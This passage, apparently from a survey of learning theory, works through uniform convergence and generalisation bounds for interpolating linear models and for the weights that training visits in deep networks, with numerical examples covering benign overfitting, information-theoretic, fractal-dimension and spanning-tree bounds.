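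Other replies kept uniform convergence but applied it to different classes, such as the simpler surrogate models of Negrea and colleagues or the low-norm interpolators that Koehler and colleagues studied. Ebtekar and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether uniform convergence can explain why practical networks do not overfit. They count the 2019 theorem among the meaningful negative results and Dziugaite and Roy's bounds among the positive indications.

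## Uniform convergence over models that fit the data exactly (2019–2023)

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out two-sided bounds over a class fixed before the sample is drawn. A weaker kind of uniform convergence might still explain why a model that has memorised noise predicts well. Most work on this possibility uses linear regression, where one can calculate both the true risk and the bounds.

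### How a model can fit noise without harm

A linear regression model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as a weighted sum $\langle w,x\rangle$. Suppose that $y=\langle w^*,x\rangle+\xi$, where the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the label noise $\xi$ is independent of $x$ and has variance $\sigma^2$. With the squared loss, which has no upper limit, the population risk is

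$$R(w)=\sigma^2+(w-w^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(w-w^*).$$

No predictor can do better than $\sigma^2$. When $d$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many weight vectors fit every training label exactly, including the noise. The standard choice is the shortest, the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w$, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

In this example, $n=200$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$. The first input coordinate has variance 1 and contributes to the label with weight 0.707, so $\|w^*\|^2=0.5$. Another 20,000 coordinates are unrelated to the label and have variance 0.0001 each, for a total of 2. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1, and the best possible risk is 0.5.

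The irrelevant part of each input has a squared length of about 2, but the irrelevant parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about 0.014. The model can therefore fit each training label separately. Adding $\xi_i/2$ times the irrelevant part of example $i$ to the weights changes the prediction on that example by $\xi_i$ and hardly affects the others. Over 200 examples, these corrections give the irrelevant weights a squared length of about 50. The corrections add $50\times0.0001=0.005$ to the risk on a new input, and estimating the one useful weight from 200 noisy labels adds another 0.0025. The model has zero training error and a risk of about 0.51.

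Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. Sort the variances of the input's independent directions as $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ and set aside the $k$ largest, where $k$ is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. The effective rank of the rest is

$$\rho_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

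which equals the number of remaining directions if they all have the same variance. Up to constant factors, noise in the labels raises the risk of $\hat w$ by

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn+\frac{n}{\rho_k}\right).$$

In the example, $k=1$ and $\rho_k=20{,}000$, so the formula gives $0.5\times(0.005+0.01)=0.0075$, the same as the direct calculation. A further term for the distorted signal is small if the total variance divided by $\lambda_1$ is small compared with $n$. Overfitting is benign when all these terms tend to zero as $n$ grows.

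The conditions for benign overfitting are strict. Bartlett and colleagues show that, with a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$ are benign only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, so they must fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. Benign overfitting is much more common when the dimension is finite but grows faster than $n$ and every direction has a little variance.

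An interpolator's expected risk can be close to the noise variance only if there are many more dimensions than examples. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) calculate that the best possible interpolator, even one chosen with knowledge of $w^*$ and $\Sigma$, has expected risk $\sigma^2(d-1)/(d-1-n)$. With 200 examples, this is about twice the noise variance for $d=400$, and about 1% above it for the 20,001 dimensions of the example.

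### Why the usual bounds fail

The natural class for $\hat w$ is the ball of weight vectors with length at most that of $\hat w$, about 7.1 in the example. This ball contains the vector with weight −7.1 on the useful coordinate and zero on the others, which has a population risk of about 61. The empirical risk on 200 examples typically differs from this by 10%, so the gap between the two risks is often about 6, twelve times the best possible risk. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest absolute gap in such a ball tends to infinity in problems of this type, even though the risk of $\hat w$ tends to $\sigma^2$.

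Choosing the class more carefully does not help. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) adapts Nagarajan and Kolter's flipping argument to regression by reversing the sign of the noise in every training label. The flipped sample is as likely as the original, and the error of its minimum-norm interpolator on each original label is twice that label's noise. The interpolator's empirical risk on the original sample is therefore about $4\sigma^2$, while its population risk is close to $\sigma^2$.

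They use this to prove that if a class contains the trained model with probability above 2/3, its largest expected gap cannot converge to $1.5\sigma^2$ or less. Zhou and colleagues raise this threshold to $3\sigma^2$ and extend the result to many other ways of choosing an interpolator, including the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the example, a two-sided bound on the risk of $\hat w$ is therefore about 1.5 at best, which is worse than the risk of always predicting zero.

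As in classification, the flipping argument affects only two-sided bounds. Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, prove a different negative result for every bound on the excess risk (the risk above the best possible) that depends only on the learned weights, $n$ and $\delta$, whether or not the bound's proof uses uniform convergence.

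The proof compares two data distributions. The first is a Gaussian distribution on which overfitting is benign. The second picks uniformly from a fixed set of $2n$ inputs drawn from the first, with fresh label noise each time. About $1.39n$ draws from the second contain about $n$ distinct inputs. The minimum-norm fit depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label of each, so it has the same distribution as a fit to about $n$ draws from a Gaussian distribution with slightly different label noise.

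On the Gaussian distribution, this fit is nearly optimal. On the second distribution, about 35% of new examples repeat an input that appeared exactly once in training. For these, the model returns the noisy training label, so its expected loss is $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. The excess risk is therefore at least about $0.35\sigma^2$.

A bound that is valid for both distributions and depends only on the weights, $n$ and $\delta$ must be large for both. Bartlett and Long conclude that for most sample sizes it exceeds a fixed constant on at least half of the samples, although the true excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Their one condition is that the bound grows by at most a constant factor when the sample size increases by up to a factor of two, which they need because the two samples differ in size.

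### Bounding a simpler model instead

Negrea and colleagues keep ordinary uniform convergence but apply it to a surrogate, a simpler model that stays close to the trained one. For any surrogate $w_0$, the generalisation gap of $\hat w$ splits into three terms:

$$R(\hat w)-\hat R(\hat w)=\big[R(\hat w)-R(w_0)\big]+\big[R(w_0)-\hat R(w_0)\big]+\big[\hat R(w_0)-\hat R(\hat w)\big].$$

Only the middle term is a generalisation gap, and it concerns the surrogate. For regression they choose the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. In the example, the average values are:

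| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $R(\hat w)-R(w_0)$ | Harm that the memorised noise does on new data | 0.0075 |
| $R(w_0)-\hat R(w_0)$ | Generalisation gap of the surrogate | 0.00005 |
| $\hat R(w_0)-\hat R(\hat w)$ | Noise that the surrogate leaves unfitted | 0.5 |

The surrogate is the projection of $w^*$ onto the space spanned by the training inputs, so it is never longer than $w^*$, while the length of $\hat w$ grows with the amount of noise it fits. Reversing the noise does not change the surrogate, so the argument against uniform convergence for $\hat w$ does not apply to it. Negrea and colleagues show that the largest gap over all possible surrogates tends to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting. They first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, and corrected the theorem after Alexander Tsigler found an error.

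Uniform convergence accounts for little of the gap. Almost all of the gap is in the third term, which is the noise variance, and the first term needs the direct calculation from the benign-overfitting paper. Nobody can compute this surrogate from data, since that would require labels without noise.

When there is no label noise to remove, Negrea and colleagues suggest forgetting part of the training data. In their example, each input is a string of $D$ random bits, and its label depends on whether at least half of the bits are zero. The learner is wrong only on inputs that are the exact opposite of a training input and are not themselves in the training set. With $n$ training examples, its risk is at most $n/2^D$, yet it misclassifies essentially all of the sample obtained by reversing every bit and label. For each prediction, the surrogate redraws the first $k$ bits of every training input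 at random and updates the label to match. The surrogate has the same risk on average as the learner, but its error on the reversed sample is only about $2^{-k}$. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits, forgetting 30 bits of each is enough for a bound below 0.0001.

Later work builds surrogates for real networks, such as compressed copies, to get numerical certificates.

### The worst interpolator of a given length

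In a 2019 talk, Mikhail Belkin said that no uniform bounds had constants tight enough to explain interpolation, and that there was "no reason they should exist". Zhou and colleagues reply that uniform convergence can still work when restricted to predictors with zero training error. This class depends on the sample, but the idea is old. The union bound for interpolators in a finite class has the same form, and Leslie Valiant built his 1984 theory of learning on such guarantees. With noisy labels, the bound has to approach $\sigma^2$ instead of zero.

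Neither a short length nor zero training error guarantees low risk on its own. The vector with −7.1 on the useful coordinate is short enough but has a training error of about 61. The weights can move in 19,801 directions without changing any fitted label, so an interpolator with no limit on its length can have an arbitrarily large risk.

Together the two conditions limit an interpolator's risk. To change the useful weight by 1 and still fit every label, the model must use the irrelevant weights to cancel the effect on all 200 examples, and those weights need a squared length of about 100. The risk can therefore rise by only about 0.01 for each unit of additional squared length, so the worst interpolator in a ball of radius $B$ has a risk of about $0.01\,B^2$.

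Zhou and colleagues prove this in the limit where the number of irrelevant coordinates goes to infinity first and $n$ second. The worst interpolator that is at most $\alpha$ times as long as $\hat w$ has risk $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. In the example, an interpolator 20% longer than $\hat w$ has a risk of at most 0.72, which is still below the risk of 1 from predicting zero. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact minimum norm. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound holds much more generally.

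### The bound of Koehler and colleagues

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the conjecture for Gaussian inputs. Split the covariance into two parts, $\Sigma_1$ for a few directions and $\Sigma_2$ for the rest, and write $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)$ for the total variance of the second part. If $B$ is at least $\|w^*\|$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

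$$\sup_{\|w\|\le B,\;\hat R(w)=0}R(w)\;\le\;(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}{n}.$$

The correction $\gamma$ vanishes as $n$ grows if $\Sigma_1$ has few directions compared with $n$ and the variance in $\Sigma_2$ is spread over many directions. In the example, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)=2$ and the leading term is $0.01\,B^2$, as before.

The proof uses an inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1985. It lets one replace a problem about a random Gaussian matrix, here the table of training inputs, with a simpler problem about two random vectors. In the simpler problem, an interpolator can exist only if

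$$R(w)=\sigma^2+(w-w^*)^{\top}\Sigma(w-w^*)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\langle h,w-w^*\rangle^2}{n},$$

where $h$ is a random vector with the same distribution as an input. The inner product of $h$ with $w$ is at most $B$ times the length of $h$, and the squared length of $h$ is about $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$. The contribution of $w^*$ is usually negligible. This gives the bound for the full covariance, and treating the few large directions separately replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma_2$.

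To apply the bound to $\hat w$, one needs a value of $B$ large enough to include it. Koehler and colleagues show that some interpolator is hardly longer than $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}$. The first part fits the signal and the second fits the noise. Putting this length into the bound gives, with a second correction $\epsilon$,

$$R(\hat w)\le(1+\gamma)(1+\epsilon)\left(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}{n}}\right)^2.$$

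Without the corrections, the example gives $(0.707+0.707\times0.1)^2=0.605$, compared with the best possible 0.5. Most of the excess comes from adding the lengths of two vectors as if they were parallel, when they are nearly perpendicular. The squared length of $\hat w$ is therefore about 51, not 60.5, which makes the leading term 0.51. This is also the true risk.

The risk of $\hat w$ therefore tends to $\sigma^2$ if three quantities tend to zero: the number of directions in $\Sigma_1$ divided by $n$, the product $\|w^*\|\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)/n}$, and $n$ divided by the effective rank of $\Sigma_2$. These conditions are slightly more general than those in the benign-overfitting paper, because the condition on $\|w^*\|$ no longer includes the variance in $\Sigma_1$.

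The theorem also covers other measures of length. For the sum of absolute weights, Koehler and colleagues gave what they believe is the first proof that the error of the smallest interpolator can approach the noise level with Gaussian inputs. But the logarithm of the number of irrelevant coordinates has to grow faster than $n$. With 200 examples, a logarithm of 200 already means about $10^{87}$ coordinates.

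### Why it is not a certificate

The leading constant has to be exactly 1. Fitting the noise requires such a long weight vector that $B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)/n$ is about $\sigma^2$ however large $n$ is, so an extra factor of 2 would make the bound in the example no better than the error from predicting zero. Zhou and colleagues note that a 2010 theorem by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari already gave a bound of this form for general data, but with an extra factor of up to $200{,}000\log^3 n$, which is about 30 million for 200 examples.

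Koehler and colleagues achieve the constant 1 only in the limit. Their correction is

$$\gamma=C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_1)}{n}}\right),\qquad C\le66,$$

where $r$ is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)$ divided by the largest variance in $\Sigma_2$, or 20,000 in the example. For $n=200$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bracket is about 0.205. With $C=66$, $\gamma$ is about 13.5, and the theorem requires it to be at most 1. Even with unlimited irrelevant directions, this would take about 32,500 examples, and the bound would then be twice its leading term. So the theorem explains why the risk of $\hat w$ approaches the noise level, but the 0.605 is not a guarantee for 200 examples. Nor can anyone confirm from a sample that the inputs are exactly Gaussian, as the proof requires.

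### Why the impossibility result does not apply

Bartlett and Long proved that no bound based only on the weights, $n$ and $\delta$ can establish benign overfitting. Koehler and colleagues reply that this rules out bounds that ignore the training error, whereas theirs applies only when the training error is zero. Bartlett and Long's construction includes a distribution with repeated inputs, where a sample contains some inputs with several conflicting labels, which no model can fit. The training error is then about $0.28\sigma^2$, so a bound that applies only to interpolators doesn't have to cover this case.

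The repeated inputs also violate the Gaussian assumption, and Koehler and colleagues' bound uses the variance of the inputs, which is not among the three quantities that Bartlett and Long allow. Bartlett and Long conclude that a bound needs extra information, such as properties of the covariance, so the two results are compatible.

### Models that fit the data imperfectly

Exact fits are a special case, since numerical precision and early stopping usually leave some training error. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extended the bound to every linear predictor. Leaving out lower-order terms, it is

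$$R(w)\le\left(\sqrt{\hat R(w)}+\|w\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}{n}}\right)^2.$$

For models that fit the data exactly, this bound reduces to the earlier one. In the example, ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, can be set to fit only half of the noise in each label. Its training error is then 0.125 and the squared length of its weights is about 13, and the formula again gives 0.51. The bound correctly predicts that this model does about as well as one that fits the labels exactly. The constant also falls from 66 to 32, but at $n=200$ the correction is still about 6, which again exceeds the theorem's limit of 1.

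Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, then handled other losses by smoothing them. The Moreau envelope of a loss $f$ lets the prediction $\hat y$ move to a better value $u$ at a price:

$$f_\lambda(\hat y,y)=\inf_u\big[f(u,y)+\lambda(u-\hat y)^2\big].$$

Their theorem bounds the population risk under the smoothed loss by the training error under the original loss plus $\lambda C(w)^2/n$ and a small error term, where $C(w)$ measures complexity and is roughly $\|w\|\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}$ here. For the squared loss, the envelope is just the loss multiplied by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so

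$$R(w)\le\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big)\hat R(w)+(1+\lambda)\frac{C(w)^2}{n}.$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ turns the right-hand side into the squared sum above. The squared hinge loss, which penalises small margins, scales in the same way, so a similar result holds for maximum-margin classifiers. The theorem also allows labels that depend nonlinearly on a few directions of the input.

*Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) extends the method to losses whose square root changes at a limited rate. It also gives a counterexample to Gaussian universality, the idea that results for Gaussian inputs carry over to other distributions. This limits these results, because their proofs all assume Gaussian inputs. The original benign-overfitting theorem needs only inputs whose independent components have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

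### Random features, and the distance to networks

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, went one step closer to networks. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights keep their random starting values, so that training sets only the output weights. They derived formulas for three quantities as the number of examples $n$, the number of features and the input dimension $D$ grow in proportion. The norm ball is slightly larger than it needs to be to contain the minimum-norm interpolator. With very many features, the quantities change with $n/D$ as follows, after subtracting the noise variance:

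| Quantity | Noisy labels | Labels without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the norm ball | grows as $(n/D)^{1/2}$ | falls as $(n/D)^{-1/2}$ |
| Risk of the worst interpolator in the ball | stays constant | falls as $(n/D)^{-1}$ |
| Risk of the minimum-norm interpolator | falls as $(n/D)^{-1}$ | falls as $(n/D)^{-2}$ |

With noisy labels, 16 times as much data makes the ordinary bound four times larger, while the true excess risk falls by a factor of 16. The bound grows because the squared norm needed to fit the noise increases in proportion to $n$. Restricting the class to interpolators stops the growth but doesn't bring the bound down to the noise level. Koehler and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the size of the norm ball, because even in linear regression, a ball that is too large by a constant factor contains interpolators whose excess risk never vanishes. They leave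 open whether the gap would disappear for a ball that just contains the trained model. Yang and colleagues obtained the growth and decay rates above by numerically fitting lines to their formulas, which rest on two assumptions about random matrices that they did not prove.

All these models are linear in the weights that training adjusts, and for linear models the norm is the right measure of complexity. Zhou and colleagues describe the corresponding measure for neural networks as an open question, and Koehler and colleagues describe extending their method to deep networks as a challenge. The norms that researchers have tried on deep networks are poor candidates because in many experiments they rose when the test error fell. When the labels are noisy, a bound of this kind for networks would also need a leading constant very close to 1. Even in linear regression, the proofs give such a constant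 only with far more than 200 examples.

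## Bounds over the region that training visits (2020–2026)

In linear regression, uniform convergence became useful once the class contained only small-norm interpolators, a set that depends on the sample. For a deep network, a small class can be made from only the weights that the optimiser visits during training. A run of 5,000 steps visits 5,000 points in a space of millions of dimensions. In *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (2024), Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the whole run holds no matter when the developer stops training, even if the data influence that decision.

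### Why the smaller class is not free

Suppose someone had written down the 5,000 points before drawing the sample. By Massart's lemma, $T$ predictors with losses between 0 and 1 have a Rademacher complexity of at most $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$. For $T=5{,}000$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the Rademacher bound on the largest gap would be about 0.05.

But a network that memorises random labels also visits 5,000 points, and its gap is 0.9, so a bound that only counts points cannot be valid. The proof fails at the step that swaps a training example with its imaginary counterpart. The swap changes nothing on average when the class is fixed, but here the class is the set of points that the training run visits, and swapping an example would have changed the run.

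A valid bound therefore needs a dependence term $I$, which measures how much the visited set $\mathcal{W}_S$ reveals about the sample $S$. In the template of Leroux and colleagues, the bound has the form $\sqrt{(C+I+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$, where $C$ is the geometric complexity of $\mathcal{W}_S$.

For 5,000 points, $C$ never needs to exceed about $\ln 5{,}000\approx8.5$, up to a constant, whatever the run's shape. So the value of the bound depends mostly on $I$. In the versions below, the $I$ term is $3\sqrt{I/(2n)}$, and keeping it under 0.1 with 50,000 examples requires $I$ to be below about 111 nats, or 160 bits.

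### Information between the sample and the weights

The simplest case uses only the final weights $W$ of a training run. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ between the training sample $S$ and the weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero if training ignores the data. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) notes that this mutual information equals the expected PAC-Bayes divergence for the best prior that does not depend on the sample.

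Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, credit Xu and Raginsky with starting the current interest in such bounds. For losses between 0 and 1, their 2017 bound is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\big[R(W)-\hat R(W)\big]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

The proof repeats the PAC-Bayes argument with the exponent $\lambda(R-\hat R)$. Hoeffding's method bounds the average exponential by $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$, so $\lambda$ times the expected gap is at most $I(S;W)+\lambda^2/(8n)$. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{8n\,I(S;W)}$ gives the result. With 50,000 examples, if the weights carry 500 nats of information about the sample, the expected gap is at most about 0.07.

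In theory the information can be infinite, even for harmless algorithms. Let $W$ be the average of $n$ numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. No noise separates $W$ from the sample, so $I(S;W)=\infty$. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) replaces the information about the whole sample with the information about each example:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\big[R(W)-\hat R(W)\big]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{I(W;Z_i)}{2}}.$$

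In the Gaussian case, each term $I(W;Z_i)$ is $\frac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$. For $n=1{,}000$ this is about 0.0005, and the bound is 0.016.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, removed the infinite values in another way. They draw $n$ pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information, CMI, measures how much the trained weights reveal about the coins to someone who can see all $2n$ examples. The coins contain only $n\ln2$ nats of information, so CMI is always finite. The expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$, which never exceeds 1.18 and is small if the weights reveal little about which examples were used for training. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that CMI is small for any algorithm whose output distribution barely changes when one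 training example is replaced, a condition that puts no limit on ordinary mutual information.

Estimating the information in millions of weights is impractical. In 2021 Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues instead grouped the data into pairs, trained a network on one example from each pair, and used the information its predictions gave about which examples it had trained on. Their bounds closely followed the true generalisation gap in deep-learning experiments. Estimating this information requires training many networks on different halves of the data.

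### A convex problem where information is the wrong measure

The output of a simple algorithm that generalises can reveal the whole training set. Let each example $z$ be one of 10 billion mutually perpendicular unit vectors, all equally likely, and let the loss be $(1-\langle w,z\rangle)/2$, which is convex and lies between 0 and 1 on the unit ball. One pass of SGD over $n=10{,}000$ examples, starting from zero with step size $1/\sqrt n$, puts a weight of 0.005 on the coordinate of each training example and leaves all other weights at zero.

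The training loss is 0.4975 and the population risk is 0.5, so the gap is 0.0025. Uniform stability gives exactly this value, because replacing one example changes the loss on any test example by at most 0.0025. But the non-zero weights identify the training examples. They therefore show which member of each pair SGD used, so CMI is almost $n\ln2$ and its bound is 1.18. The bound from $I(S;W)$ is 2.7 and the one from single examples is 2.6.

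Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues likewise give a counterexample in which most bounds of this kind fail and uniform stability succeeds. They argue that the bounds fail because these measures depend only on ratios of probabilities and so ignore geometry. In the example above, the weights differ from sample to sample in a recognisable way, but by amounts too small to matter for the loss. They study bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two weight settings are.

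### A prior over whole sets

To cover an entire run, Dupuis and colleagues place the PAC-Bayes prior and posterior on sets of weights instead of single weight settings. The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over sets, chosen before the data. The posterior $\rho_S$ is the distribution of the set $\mathcal{W}$ that a random run visits when trained on $S$. For losses between 0 and 1 and any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the run,

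$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})+\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)+\frac{9\lambda}{8n}.$$

The ratio $d\rho_S/d\pi$ measures how much more likely the run's set is after training on $S$ than under the prior. A set drawn from the prior is independent of the sample, so the swapping argument is valid for it, and the logarithm of the ratio is the penalty for moving from the prior to the posterior. If the set was fixed in advance, the ratio is 1 and choosing the best $\lambda$ recovers the classical Rademacher bound.

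Dupuis and colleagues also extend the lower bound on the largest absolute gap from fixed classes to these sets, but the extended bound includes the same kind of information term.

The information term has an explicit form for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise added to the weights at every step. If the prior is the same random walk without the gradient, a gradient step of length $a$, with noise of standard deviation $s$ on each weight, adds $a^2/(2s^2)$ to the divergence. With $a=s=0.01$, 10,000 steps add 5,000 nats, and the bound for 50,000 examples is about 0.71. With $s=0.001$, they add 500,000 nats and the bound is vacuous. Even $s=0.01$ is a lot of noise. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector added at each step has a length of about 10, a thousand times that of the gradient step.

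Nobody has a usable value of this term for ordinary SGD or for Adam, the optimiser used to train many large models. The term can be large. Suppose the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed, so that the sample determines the run. Suppose also that the photographs are fixed, the labels are $n$ fair coin flips and each labelling leads to a different run. The information is then $n\ln2$ nats, and $3\sqrt{I/(2n)}$ is 1.77 for every $n$.

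### Fractal dimension

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of a run by the roughness of its path. Cover a set with balls of radius $r$. The number of balls grows like $1/r$ for a line and like $1/r^2$ for a filled square, and the exponent is the dimension of the set. (They use the Hausdorff dimension, which agrees with this exponent for regular enough sets.)

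A particle in Brownian motion takes time of order $r^2$ to travel a distance $r$, so covering its path takes on the order of $1/r^2$ balls of radius $r$. The path has dimension 2 even in a space of a million dimensions. Measurements had suggested that the noise in SGD's gradients has heavy tails, so very large jumps are far more common than under a Gaussian. In the corresponding random process, travelling a distance $r$ takes time of order $r^\alpha$ with $\alpha<2$, and the path has dimension $\alpha$. Heavier tails give a smaller $\alpha$ and so a simpler path.

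For a bounded loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the weights, and under regularity conditions on the path, their theorem states that for large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}_S}|R(w)-\hat R(w)|\le2\sqrt{\frac{(\dim\mathcal{W}_S+1)\ln^2(nL^2)+\ln(7M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With $n=50{,}000$, $L=1$, dimension 1.5 and $M=1$, the right-hand side is 0.15. The constant $M$ limits how far the visited set and the training losses depart from independence, so $\ln M$ is the information term. $M$ is 1 when the two are independent and larger when the run uses its data. Şimşekli and colleagues concede that their condition on $M$ is hard to verify.

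Their experiments tested the dimension rather than the bound. They trained convolutional VGG networks with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million weights on CIFAR-10, using various step sizes and batch sizes. They estimated $\alpha$ for each layer from the last pass over the data and took the largest value as the estimate of the dimension. Networks with a higher estimated dimension had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. The four-layer network had far fewer weights than the others but a much higher estimated dimension and a much larger gap.

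The theorem concerns a continuous random process, whereas SGD takes separate steps. The finite set of points that SGD visits has dimension 0, or 1 if the points are joined by straight lines, so taken literally the dimension is the same for every network. The estimates measure the noise of a process that is supposed to resemble SGD. Şimşekli and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the theorem as first published, and an imprecise definition that Nagarajan had pointed out.

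Later papers used tools from topology to estimate the dimension from the points. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) found that training settings confound the correlation between this estimate and the gap. A larger learning rate, for example, could change both without one causing the other. The dimension also failed to predict the gap for networks trained from poor starting weights.

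### The length of a spanning tree

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the continuous process and measured the finite set of visited points directly. The minimum spanning tree of these points is the set of straight edges that connects them all with the smallest total length. That length, $E$, measures how spread out the run is.

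Take a run with two weights that bounces between the walls of a valley, visiting (0,0), (4,0), (0,1), (4,1) and (0,2). The distance travelled is $4+\sqrt{17}+4+\sqrt{17}\approx16.2$. To build the tree, add the shortest available edge again and again, skipping any that would close a loop:

- (0,0) to (0,1), length 1
- (0,1) to (0,2), length 1
- (4,0) to (4,1), length 1
- (0,0) to (4,0), length 4

The tree has length 7. A run that took four steps of length 4 in a straight line would travel almost as far, but its tree would have length 16. Repeated movement over the same ground therefore doesn't add to the tree's length.

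For a loss between 0 and 1 with the constant $L$ as before, Andreeva and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}_S}\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big)\le2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1+4L\sqrt n\,E)}{n}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $I_\infty$ is the total mutual information between the sample and the run. It is a worst-case version of $I(S;W)$, determined by the event whose probability the dependence increases by the largest factor. They have a similar bound that uses positive magnitude, an effective number of distinct points at a chosen scale. For two points a distance $r$ apart, the positive magnitude at scale $s$ is $2/(1+e^{-sr})$, which rises from about 1 when the points nearly coincide to about 2 when they are far apart.

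The experiments tested both measures on transformers for images (ViT and Swin) and on networks for graphs (GraphSage and GatedGCN). Each run started from weights that already had high training accuracy and continued for 5,000 steps, mostly with Adam, for every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap, which is the worst test error during the run minus the final training error. The distance between two points in weight space is the average difference between their losses on training examples.

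| Measure | ViT, CIFAR-10 | Swin, CIFAR-100 | GraphSage, MNIST | GatedGCN, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning-tree length | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Positive magnitude, $s=\sqrt n$ | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Estimated fractal dimension | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.35 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.86 means that the tree length puts about 93% of the pairs of networks in the right order. When only the batch size varied on ViT, the fractal dimension also had a correlation of the wrong sign, −0.67, compared with +0.67 for the tree length.

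The theorem does not explain these correlations. With 50,000 examples and a logarithm of about 9, the first term is 0.038, and doubling the tree length raises it only to 0.039. Simply counting the 5,000 points already gives 0.037, and the tree improves on that only if its average edge changes the loss by less than about $1/(4\sqrt n)$, or 0.001. If tree length does track the gap, the connection must come from $I_\infty$ or from something outside the theorem. Andreeva and colleagues know of no way to evaluate $I_\infty$ for these runs, and they say they aim to show a correlation, not compute a bound. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the topological bounds to models that generate images by removing noise step by step, and the extended bounds still contain the information term.

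### Replacing information with stability

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* removes the information term. Train twice with the same random choices, on samples that differ in $J$ examples. The algorithm is stable with parameter $\beta$ if every point of one run has a partner on the other whose loss on any example differs by at most $J\beta$, on average over the random choices. If $J$ divides $n$, then

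$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}_S}\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big)\le2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}_J(\mathcal{W}_S)+2J\beta,$$

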